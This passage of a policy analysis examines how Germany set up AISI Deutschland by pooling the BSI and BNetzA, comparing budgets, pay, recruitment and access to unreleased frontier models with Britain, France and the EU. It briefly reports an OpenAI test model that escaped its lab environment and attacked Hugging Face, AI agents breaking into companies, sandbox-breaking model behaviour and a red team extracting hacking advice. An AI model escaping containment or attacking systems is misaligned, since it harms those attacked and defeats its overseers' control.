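The AfD also asked whether the government would set up a central testing body for AI systems that can modify themselves. The government replied only that a future law would decide which authorities were responsible, and that ministries were still discussing the draft. It referred six further questions back to this reply, including one about how many posts the supervisory authorities had received. It did not say whether Germany needed a new body, but the question was narrower than the one of January 2024, so this silence does not amount to a rejection. Supporters of integration could argue that an institute would cost too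 much, duplicate the BSI's work or be unsuitable for a country of Germany's size, but the government made none of these arguments here.

The German government described the Seoul summit as showing that international cooperation on safety involved research programmes and supervisory authorities as well as safety institutes. That is a fair reading of the leaders' declaration, and under it Germany could take part through its existing agencies. One of those agencies, the BSI, represented Germany at an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025, as dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* reports.

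### What was missing

The arrangement produced research, professorships, security guidance and the beginnings of a quality standard. But Fox and Leicht wrote in March 2025 that "AI strategy" and "key technology" had become phrases in German politics that understated AI's importance for national security. They also cited an open letter in which German AI researchers called for an institute and found that a coordinated approach was still lacking while other countries were already founding a second wave of institutes.

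The government's answer of July 2025 gives some support to this complaint. Asked about the Claude Opus 4 test, the government said it had no further information. It drew on various sources for the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models, but named only the International AI Safety Report, the survey of the science that the countries at Bletchley had commissioned. That report is a sound basis for general policy, but it summarises existing research. A government that depends on it will learn about a new model late, and usually from the same documents as everybody else.

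The BSI had identified part of the problem two years earlier. In its 2023 statement it admitted that suitable criteria, methods and tools for proving that an AI system met its requirements did not yet exist, and said it was working on them with partners. It also favoured giving selected public bodies or researchers confidential access to the parameters of very large and important models, so that they could develop better ways of detecting machine-written text. This went further than Britain's requests to developers that autumn, which did not include model weights. The BSI therefore had the expertise to see what was needed, but it lacked a mandate and a team large enough to act on it. In spring 2026 the German government did not at first get access to Claude Mythos.

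These gaps are not an inevitable result of using existing agencies. The government could have given the BSI 100 more specialists and told them to test frontier models. A supporter of integration can therefore argue that Germany's experience is evidence against underfunding and vague mandates more than against integration. This argument has merit, but it implies that a team within the BSI would have needed a protected budget and a single task, which would have made it much like a dedicated institute.

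### Preference and delay

A government that prefers to use existing agencies should explain why, name the agency responsible for each risk, and give that agency money and powers. Germany partly explained its preference. In January 2024 it had a view about where to regulate AI, which the BSI had explained with some care. By July 2025 it could also name the AI Office and the BSI. It still had not provided the money or many of the powers, and delay explains this better than a preference for existing agencies does.

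Germany decided to add an institute to its system of existing authorities before that system had its full legal basis, so nobody can say how well the system would have worked on its own. Every member state had to name its authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025, as the Bundesregierung (2026) acknowledged in its implementing bill. The cabinet did not adopt that bill until 10 February 2026, and then sent it to the upper house as especially urgent. The Bundestag was due to pass it on the evening of 11 June, according to Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). The National Security Council had decided to found the institute three days earlier.

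Critics may blame the delay on integration, with some reason, since a plan that involves many ministries and 16 states needs all of them to agree. Britain went from a taskforce to an institute in about half a year, largely because it did not need a new law. But even with an institute, EU law would have required Germany to name enforcement authorities, which was the slow part. Germany could have founded a small testing team while the ministries argued about the rest.

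Other countries' records, such as Australia's, are harder to interpret. Its cybersecurity centre led the 2024 guidance on using AI safely that the BSI helped to publish, so Australia too had an existing agency working in the field. Australia was also a founding member of the international network, which did not require members to have an institute. Fox and Leicht did not list Australia among the countries with an institute in March 2025, but Bitkom did in June 2026. Neither list is complete, so they are only a rough guide to when Australia founded its institute. Still, Australia evidently did not consider an institute superfluous, despite having a capable cybersecurity agency and a seat in the network.

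Italy, which like Germany signed the Seoul statement without joining the network, appears to have taken no such step, and it is absent from Bitkom's list. As an EU member, Italy can rely on the AI Office as Germany did, so it could make the same argument for integration. But a government may lack an institute without having accepted that argument, as the German government's answers of January 2024 and July 2025 show.

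## The case for pooling agencies in one body, as in France and Germany now

A government can have capable agencies and still have nobody in charge of a risk that falls between them, as Germany did before June 2026. Pooling lets the government put somebody in charge without creating another agency. It gives specialists from several agencies a common name and a joint list of tasks, ideally with a director and a work plan, while they remain employees of their own agencies.

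### Speed without a new law

Pooling agencies is quick. Germany's National Security Council decided on an institute on 8 June 2026. In early August, a spokesperson for the digital ministry confirmed that the institute's core was already working, according to Pralle and colleagues. The government formally opened it on 31 August, 12 weeks after the decision. The German law implementing the EU's AI Act took much longer. The cabinet adopted the bill in February, and the law took effect on 29 July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). An institute that needed its own statute would have had to go through the same process and probably could not have opened in 2026.

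Britain avoided this delay too, because its taskforce was part of a ministry and needed no law. So pooling is faster than founding a new authority or state-owned company, but not necessarily faster than setting up a team inside a ministry. Pooling does provide staff from the first day, whereas Britain's taskforce had to recruit almost all its researchers.

A pooled body also gives other governments a point of contact. By early August the German core team was talking to the AI Office and to its counterparts in France and Britain. An ally with a sensitive finding now knows whom to call in Berlin, but whether it shares the finding still depends, as Fox and Leicht argued, on the competence of the staff there.

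Existing agencies have less reason to resist a pooled body than to resist a new authority, which would compete with them for specialists, money and responsibilities. Even Bitkom, which wants a dedicated institute, insists that the institute must not duplicate the BSI or the BNetzA. Two agencies under one name are also a modest version of the umbrella structure Kevin Baum proposed, although CERTAIN describes his version as also having links to standards bodies and AI developers.

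### France's INESIA

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) brings together four existing organisations. Wählisch describes their fields as cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, and notes that France chose this arrangement instead of creating a separate legal entity.

Evaluating AI models draws on several kinds of expertise, and few single agencies have them all. If a new model seems to be good at finding weaknesses in software, for example, cybersecurity specialists can say what an attacker would do with that skill, and researchers can work out how to get the model's best performance. A testing laboratory can repeat the measurement to check the result, and regulatory experts can say what it means for the developer's legal duties.

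Such cooperation does not strictly require a new legal entity either. The four organisations can already employ people, sign contracts and handle confidential material, whereas a new entity would need its own administration before it could do any of that. The disadvantage is that a body with no legal existence cannot sign a contract with a developer in its own name, so one or more of its members must sign and then decide who may see which material. UK AISI has no separate legal existence either, but it belongs to a single department, which can sign for the whole team.

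INESIA's guidance for evaluators who are short of time, computing power or access shows what a pooled body can produce. It draws on experience from several fields, and writing it does not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model. France has belonged to the international network since its launch, so a country does not need a British-style institute to contribute to the science of measurement. But neither fact shows that INESIA could examine a model like Claude Mythos in the short time before its release, because that would require several organisations to free their best people at once.

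Germany's pool is narrower than France's. Its core consists of the BSI, which handles cybersecurity, and the BNetzA, which handles regulation. The BSI also develops test methods, but neither agency is primarily a research organisation or a testing laboratory. Germany has such organisations, including the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, but left them out of the core.

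### How Germany changed course

The arguments for a German institute were more than a year old when the government accepted them. Fox and Leicht argued for one in March 2025, and a group of researchers proposed a broad design that October. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos. dpa-AFX reported that the model had found security holes in various programs, some of them unnoticed for decades. According to Wählisch, Germans began to debate publicly whether attackers could use it against the country's financial system. The German government had no access to the model at first, so it could not check this itself. The BSI said only that it was in contact with Anthropic.

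The National Security Council took its decision on 8 June. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which the government created in 2025 to respond quickly to crises and threats. At the same meeting, it discussed the Middle East and ordered a review of the laws on supplying the population and the armed forces in an emergency. The government had therefore begun to treat frontier AI as a question of national security, whereas a year earlier it had answered Parliament's questions on the subject mainly by referring to EU law and the BSI. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger said the institute's experts should quickly test new models such as Mythos and cited the British institute as an example to follow.

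The Mythos debate best explains the change of course. Germany's commitment at Seoul had not produced an institute in two years, whereas the decision came about two months after Anthropic's announcement. The urgency probably also explains why Germany chose a pooled body. A BSI spokesman said the two lead ministries, interior and digital, wanted to move quickly because the technology was developing so fast. Using two existing agencies let them start before settling the institute's name, site or legal form.

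The ministries then had to choose a site, and several regions competed for it. Saarland wanted the institute in Saarbrücken, where the DFKI, CISPA and branch offices of both core agencies are close together, and its premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, possibly including rent for a time. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag for Dresden and Darmstadt. The two ministries and the Chancellery chose Berlin, probably to keep the institute close to the government's work, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026), which relies on a Politico report. Pralle and colleagues consider Berlin sensible because the institute will have to advise ministries at short notice and may discuss classified material with them.

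AISI Deutschland started work on 31 August. A joint notice from the two ministries, reported by dpa-AFX, tasked it with assessing the opportunities and risks of AI models for Germany, making the country more resilient, advising the federal government, cooperating with European and transatlantic partners, and working towards common international standards. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt presented it as a basis for catching up internationally in AI, while BSI president Claudia Plattner stressed the changed security situation and digital sovereignty. The ministers and the agencies evidently want somewhat different things from it, and the dispute over its remit continues.

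The government plans to expand the institute's range of subjects and its capacity in a second phase, but has not decided where the expanded institute will be. Saarland's economics minister said he would have preferred one decision for the whole institute, and that his state would try again. Postponing the decision helped the institute open quickly, but a specialist thinking of moving to Berlin to work there cannot be sure the job will stay in the city.

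### The costs of shared control

Specialists in a pooled body have two sets of duties, and the older set usually has the stronger legal basis. On 29 July the Bundesnetzagentur became Germany's market surveillance authority for the AI Act, its single point of contact and the office that receives complaints. Within days the digital ministry described the agency as half of a working safety institute. If a developer offered a model for two weeks of testing while the agency had a backlog of complaints, managers would have to decide how to divide staff between the two. The AI Act work would probably take precedence, because it is a statutory duty and the institute rests only on a government decision.

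An agency's public role can also conflict with the institute's. In October Plattner told *Der Spiegel* that all the large AI providers, American and Chinese, paid far too little attention to security. She called for rules that go beyond voluntary commitments and for a body to check compliance, according to Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. As head of a cybersecurity authority, she had good reason to say this after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems. But her agency also supplies half of a non-regulatory institute that needs the AI providers' goodwill. Developers may be even more wary of the BNetzA, which could use what they disclose against them.

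Dividing responsibility between two agencies also causes difficulty when an incident concerns both. mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* reports that the BSI investigated the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI test model reportedly left its laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The BSI was the natural agency to investigate a cyber-attack, but an unplanned break-in is also a safety matter, so it also falls to the BNetzA. If the two agencies disagree about such a case, they have no common director to settle it, and the question goes to two ministries. Bitkom wants the digital ministry to have the clear lead partly to avoid such coordination.

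Germany's record so far only partly supports the complaint that shared control is slow. The two ministries opened the institute within three months of the decision and agreed with the Chancellery to put it in Berlin, despite pressure from several states. They have been slower on questions that commit the government for years. In July the government told Parliament that it could not yet detail the long-term legal structure, and three months later it still had no concrete plans.

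A pooled body also lacks whatever expertise its member agencies lack. Proposals for the German institute include research on chemical and biological weapons, which UK AISI already studies. Cybersecurity specialists and network regulators do not usually know how a pathogen spreads or which laboratory step an amateur would get wrong. The institute would have to hire people with that knowledge or borrow them from a third agency.

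Hiring is difficult because a pool has no pay rules of its own. Its specialists remain employees of federal agencies, under the usual salary restrictions. dts Nachrichtenagentur reports that the institute is supposed to attract top staff, including from abroad. One proposal is to make hiring easier by turning the institute into a federally owned company.

### A first stage

Supporters of pooling can accept most of these objections and reply that a government needs people working on AI safety before it has settled on a permanent structure. In the meantime, a small team from two agencies can establish contacts, learn which skills it lacks and advise ministers.

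Several groups want Germany to build on what it has. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, and its partner TÜV AI.Lab proposed in November that AISI Deutschland should grow step by step into an independent institution with a clear mandate and enough resources. It would develop its own expertise in frontier models and bring in outside testers who know industry, transport and energy supply. The two organisations argue that this would let the institute act quickly. They have an interest in the plan, since it would give independent testing organisations much of the technical work. But others support the general direction, including the Greens in their Bundestag motion.

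The strength of the reply depends on the plan for the second stage, and Germany's plan is vague. On 27 October 2026 the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) summarised the government's answer to a parliamentary question. The government intended to build up the institute step by step, but had no concrete plans for its long-term organisation, staff or finances. A dated plan with a budget would make it much easier to believe that the present arrangement is temporary.

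The public cannot work out from the federal budget what the government intends to spend on AI, let alone on AI safety. In *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, the news site netzpolitik.org examined the 2027 budget while it was under negotiation in November. Only three of more than 80 lines in the digital ministry's part of the core budget clearly concerned AI, and the ministry did not answer a question about how its AI spending broke down. The €250 million in mobiFlip's headline about "safe AI" is the upper limit of a framework contract for AI platform services, not money for the institute. Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the institute's first two years, released in stages.

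Starting with a pool also carries a political risk. Once ministers can point to an institute, they are under less pressure to pay for a better one. The agencies that lend their specialists may come to oppose a separate body that would take those people away. None of this is inevitable, but the pool will become harder to replace the longer it lasts.

The institute's early results are modest. By late October, according to mobiFlip, the BSI was still in contact with Anthropic but had not tested Mythos itself. Wildberger had named Mythos more than four months earlier as the kind of model the experts should test quickly. The delay is little evidence for or against pooling, since a dedicated institute could not have tested the model without access either. But Germany still depended on others for its knowledge of the model that had prompted it to act.

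### Institute or integration?

Countries use the word "institute" for very different arrangements. Wählisch counts Japan, Singapore, India and Canada among the countries that have established institutes, but he also counts France, whose institute is four organisations working together. Being listed therefore does not show that a country has a team of its own. The table below compares four bodies by who employs the specialists and who can act against a company.

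| Body | Who employs the specialists | Legal form | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Britain | The Cabinet Office, and until July 2026 the technology ministry | Part of a government department | None |
| INESIA, France | Four existing organisations | No separate legal entity | Any powers remain with its members |
| AISI Deutschland | The BSI and the BNetzA | Virtual institution, permanent form undecided | None of its own, though both agencies have enforcement powers |
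| AI Office, European Union | The European Commission | Part of the Commission | Enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models |

Despite its name, AISI Deutschland is so far a form of integration rather than a dedicated institute. Its core staff belong to two agencies, and the government has no concrete plan for its long-term finances. dpa-AFX's report on the opening quotes two ministers and the president of the BSI, but no director of the institute.

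The new name still lets the government say which agencies do the work of a safety institute and what each one does, which it could not do in January 2024. The pool also has an explicit mandate to assess advanced models, which the BSI previously lacked.

Germany could turn this pool into a dedicated institute without first settling its legal form or permanent site, since Britain built its institute inside an ordinary ministry. The government could appoint a director with a protected budget and release a group of specialists from their other duties while the debate continues over whether to make the institute a state-owned company and whether to base it in Saarbrücken.

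## Recruiting and paying specialists

A protected budget helps only if an institute can spend it on people who know how to test frontier models. Supporters of a dedicated institute often say that existing agencies pay too little and hire too slowly to attract such people. Britain's record suggests that a testing team does need its own money and pay rules. But Britain arranged both inside an ordinary ministry, which weakens the claim that the team must be legally separate from the rest of government.

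### Budgets

Britain started the Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023. The next big commitment came in the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. The technology ministry got £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for UK AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Britain therefore funds its dedicated institute from the budget for its growth plan.

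HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets until 2028-29 and capital budgets until 2029-30. Because 2025-26 already had a budget, the £240 million has to last three or four years, which comes to £80 million or £60 million a year. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, which is between those amounts, so the £240 million and the £66 million a year are probably the same money. An opinion article in Mint mentions them together as if the institute had both.

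The government announced a further £120 million for UK AISI on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give a period for this money, though it says the AI Economics Institute will receive its £23 million over three years. If UK AISI's increase also covers three years, its annual budget will rise by £40 million to about £106 million. Over a longer period, the annual rise would be smaller. The industry association techUK had asked for more funding for the institute and counted the increase as a "welcome win" in its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

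UK AISI may spend some of the new money competing with other public bodies for staff. The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Both bodies will probably want some of the same specialists as UK AISI.

The British institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The newspaper compares this with £360 million of government backing for the British institute, but that sum covers several years. Britain spends about nine times as much per year.

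The table below gives the amounts in euros, converted at €1.15 to the pound, roughly the rate Bitkom used for the British budget. It converts dollars at $1.34 to the pound, from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so a dollar is worth about €0.86.

| Budget or proposal | Original amount | In euros |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, annual funding in 2026 | £66 million a year | About €76 million a year |
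| UK AISI, settlement of June 2025 | £240 million over three or four years | About €276 million in total |
| UK AISI, increase of October 2026 | £120 million, no period given | About €138 million in total |
| CAISI, 2026 | $10 million | About €9 million |
| AISI Deutschland, government allocation | No known figure | No known figure |
| Bitkom's proposal, first two years | At least €100 million in total | At least €50 million a year |
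| Bitkom's proposal, later years | At least €75 million a year | At least €75 million a year |

CAISI and UK AISI are both dedicated teams inside larger departments. The difference between their budgets shows that founding an institute does not guarantee it much money.

How Germany compares will remain unclear until its government decides on AISI Deutschland's long-term funding. Most German proposals use the British figure as a starting point. Pralle and colleagues found that the proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Bitkom's plan would give the institute less money than its British counterpart for the first two years and about the same afterwards.

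Bitkom would make each stage of funding depend on hiring top people. This protects taxpayers from paying for an institute that cannot find good staff. But a well-known researcher deciding whether to move to Berlin will want to know that there is money for a team and computing, and under Bitkom's plan some of that money would depend on researchers having already accepted. Guaranteeing the founding team's budget and making only the later stages conditional would avoid this problem.

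### Pay inside a ministry

In 2023 the British team had 14 researchers, according to a minister's written answer on Parallel Parliament. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees and Bitkom more than 250. The figures most likely differ because the newspaper counted only technical staff.

The institute pays these specialists far more than is usual for their civil service grade. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement from August 2026, divides each salary into a base and a "technical allowance". At the lowest of the five levels, the base is £39,850 and the allowance is between £25,150 and £35,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half of the £145,000 total (about €167,000).

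The base salary is only a rough guide to what these people would earn elsewhere in government. The civil service has a separate pay framework for digital and data specialists, but according to the advertisement, the post falls outside that framework because it requires such deep expertise in frontier AI. The pay advantage would probably be smaller when compared with the pay of specialists under that framework.

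UK AISI could pay specialists more than the technology ministry's ordinary pay rules allowed while it was a directorate of that ministry. Its staff were civil servants, bound by the Civil Service Code and subject to the usual background checks. The higher pay required an exception to the ministry's rules, but not a separate company or authority.

A separate legal form does not guarantee high pay. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is outside the civil service, yet in June 2026 it advertised a research post in AI security at £45,505 to £51,465, well below the pay at UK AISI's lowest level. The Alan Turing Institute (2026) offered £96,000 to £115,000 for another post, in fundamental research, so it can pay more, though the posts may differ in seniority.

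UK AISI's pay advantage may be shrinking. Its advertisements from April 2025, on the job site Jobijoba, and August 2026 list the same total salaries. Between the two, the institute raised the base salary at the lowest level by £4,130 and cut the allowance by the same amount. New recruits at that level gained a larger pension contribution, because the employer calculates it on the base, but no extra pay. A report by the payroll company Rise, cited by Pralle and colleagues, found that market pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment had risen by 45 per cent since 2023.

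The institute could probably afford to pay more. Even if all 250 staff earned the maximum of £145,000, their salaries would cost about £36 million a year, a little over half of its £66 million budget. Pensions and employer's taxes would add to this, but many staff earn much less than the maximum. A larger budget will therefore do little to help recruitment unless the government also raises the limit on individual salaries.

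### What a government cannot match

According to The New York Times, many of the institute's staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars for what some called a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice in about six hours. Few other employers could offer him that work with government authority.

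Conflict-of-interest rules can cost a recruit even more than the lower salary. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. A German institute would face the same difficulty whatever its legal form, since it could hardly let its testers own shares in the companies whose models they test.

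A pay exemption might therefore bring Germany up to the British level, but that level still depends on people willing to earn less than they could elsewhere. Bitkom accepts this and expects the main attractions to be the mission, the speed of work and the technical quality of the team, though it also wants salaries above the public pay scale. An existing agency could offer some of these attractions too.

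Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. But some posts need a security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten or more for the highest level. A researcher who has just moved from California may therefore be able to test a chatbot's safeguards immediately but have to wait years to work with the most secret intelligence. Germany also hopes to recruit abroad, and its institute will probably need both foreign specialists and colleagues who already hold a clearance.

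### Computing power

UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing capacity. The money pays for national facilities that the institute does not own, namely the AI Research Resource and a programme for exascale supercomputers, which can carry out at least a billion billion calculations a second. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report, the AI Research Resource also gives free computing time to researchers, businesses and start-ups.

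The institute's advantage is priority access to a public supercomputer, which a government can give to any team. Ministers could order the same priority for a unit in Germany's BSI. Computing power is therefore a weaker reason than pay for having a separate body.

Security is the harder requirement. Bitkom treats secure technical infrastructure as a precondition for access to models, because a developer will not want its unreleased model on a computer that others can break into. An existing cybersecurity agency may have an advantage here over a new institute, which would have to build or borrow secure systems.

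### The German pay rule

German law makes it harder to copy the British solution. A researcher who joined AISI Deutschland today would have to work for one of the two agencies behind it and accept public-sector pay.

Pralle and colleagues favour a federally owned GmbH, a limited company. Public-sector collective agreements would not bind it as they bind a federal authority. But it would still be federally funded, so it would fall under the *Besserstellungsverbot*, the rule against paying staff more than comparable federal employees. Without an exemption, it would therefore face almost the same pay limit as an agency.

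Germany has already made an exception for its innovation agency, SPRIND, a federally owned GmbH that funds high-risk projects. The SPRIND Act of 2023 lets the company decide for itself to pay someone more when there are compelling reasons. Legislators wanted SPRIND to be able to negotiate quickly and make binding offers in highly competitive fields. Frontier AI researchers with offers from developers are unlikely to wait for two ministries to discuss their salaries.

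The SPRIND Act also lets the company carry over up to 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation into the next year. Federal money is normally tied to the year for which parliament approved it, so a body that hires more slowly than planned may lose what it has not spent, although the Federal Budget Code allows exceptions. With Bitkom's €75 million a year, the same rule would let an AI institute carry over up to €22.5 million. It could then use the money from a post left unfilled in autumn to test a new model released in spring.

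Neither freedom comes automatically with the legal form. As Pralle and colleagues stress, the Bundestag would have to write both into a law for the institute, as it did for SPRIND. Bitkom also proposes a law to grant the pay exemption, after the cabinet has quickly founded a GmbH.

Between the cabinet decision and the law, the company would have to recruit under the ordinary pay limit. This could make it hard to hire the technical head and founding team that Bitkom considers decisive, just when it needs them. The government could pass the law first, which would take longer, or make temporary arrangements for a few people, such as secondments from universities.

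An institute set up as a GmbH might find it easier to hire leading researchers, but at first it might find it harder than a federal agency would to give them access to intelligence. The BSI and the ministries already work with classified information, whereas Bitkom wants the law to give the institute access to it in the medium term.

As sole shareholder, the government would still control the company. It would appoint the executive director, could give instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Pralle and colleagues see this as enough to keep the institute democratically accountable, but they leave open whether a body under public law could get comparable freedom over pay and budgets. If it could, Germany would have much less reason to found a company, because it could give the exemption to a team inside an existing agency, much as Britain did.

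### What would settle the question

Staff totals depend too heavily on budget to show which arrangement recruits best. A better comparison would look at similar technical posts in UK AISI, the BSI's AI units, France's INESIA and the EU's AI Office, and measure how long each post stayed empty, how many candidates turned down an offer, and how many recruits stayed at least two years. It would also have to adjust for salary, since a well-paid team inside an agency might do better than a badly paid independent one.

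There is much less public evidence on Britain. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings, at least four of which only invited expressions of interest. The institute might have filled most of its posts, or it might have been waiting to learn what its new budget would allow.

Its leadership has changed. In June 2026 Adam Beaumont was interim director and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist. By November the institute's careers page listed Irving as its former chief scientist, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026) had written *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors. Jade Leung had moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair, and in October the institute was advertising for a research director. Some turnover is natural when people join for a limited time, and the move to the Cabinet Office may have unsettled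 others. The job titles don't show why anyone left or whether more junior researchers stayed.

SPRIND is the most useful test case for Germany. It was already a federally owned GmbH before the 2023 law, which gave it more freedom over pay without changing its legal form. If SPRIND filled specialist posts faster and kept people longer after the law, the pay exemption was probably the reason. If little changed, Germany should be cautious about spending a year or more on a new company and a new law to improve recruitment.

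## Access to unreleased models

Even the best testers can do little to assess an unreleased model if its developer won't give them access. Supporters of a dedicated institute claim that developers will grant this access to a specialist body without regulatory powers, but not to a ministry or a regulator. UK AISI built up its access while it was part of a ministry, so the claim about ministries is not literally true. The events of 2026 also suggest that the American government can interrupt even a well-established access arrangement.

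Access varies in depth as well as timing. Any customer can test a released model with its safeguards on. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models with the cyber safeguards disabled. Such tests show what an attacker could do after stealing a model or getting round its safeguards. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, these tests require the developer's help.

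### The record of 2026

In January, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such access, for commercial and security reasons. The public record is therefore incomplete, and the institute may have tested models that nobody has mentioned in public.

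In April, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and published the results, while the German government at first had no access to the model. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament in May that the institute had "engaged with" all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, which could mean less than a full test. On 16 June, a minister in the House of Lords said that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. Fable is the version of Mythos that Anthropic sells more widely, with stricter safeguards.

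The same month, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times got the story from British officials, who feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

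Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, then confirmed the story in writing to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. According to his letter, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter, in which de Zoete also said that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. He credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with letting it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, but did not publicly explain the restriction.

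Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had asked for a meeting with the institute in July and waited almost two months for a response. The date it was then offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity. The administration wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).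 *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior US official who gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The request is credible because officials in both governments described it, but the British official was also unnamed. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government said only that it continued to work closely with the United States and the developers. Nobody has confirmed on the record whether UK AISI saw Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna before their release.

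It is also uncertain whether the White House caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Several news reports say it did, but Anthropic released that model more than three weeks before Politico's story. However, the US official said the policy had been to review "every new frontier model" first, so the request may well predate the story. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed the connection.

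The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had reversed its position. Spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. This is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer, especially if it began with Mythos 5.1.

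*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the Telegraph's report that lobbying by Narayan, Britain's AI minister, led the White House to reverse its ban. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said at Imperial College London the next day that the government had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain" access, and that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

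This statement is on the record, but testing a Google model doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies in Politico's report, had resumed sharing theirs. Narayan did not name all the models, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan was "very confident" that testing would continue, but told reporters that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

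By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were again giving UK AISI unreleased models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and that UK AISI had tested the underlying model before its release, together with the non-profit METR and Frontier Design. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later and said that the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

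### Four explanations

People explain this record in four ways, and each explanation makes a different prediction:

- If technical competence decides, developers will go to whoever finds the most useful problems, in any country.
- If trust decides, they will go to testers who keep secrets, protect the model and do not use findings against them. Access should then change only when the relationship does.
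- If legal power decides, governments that can demand a model will get it and the others will depend on favours.
- If the developer's home government decides, American bodies will come first, and access for all foreigners will rise and fall with policy in Washington.

The table compares these predictions with the main events. ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

| Event in 2026 | Competence | Trust | Legal power | Home government |
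|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI tested Mythos Preview while Germany had no access | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Does not explain the difference |
| Only US organisations had Mythos 5.1 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Unclear | Fits |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Fits if a US review came first |
| ENISA got Mythos 5 late and did not get Mythos 5.1 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Fits |
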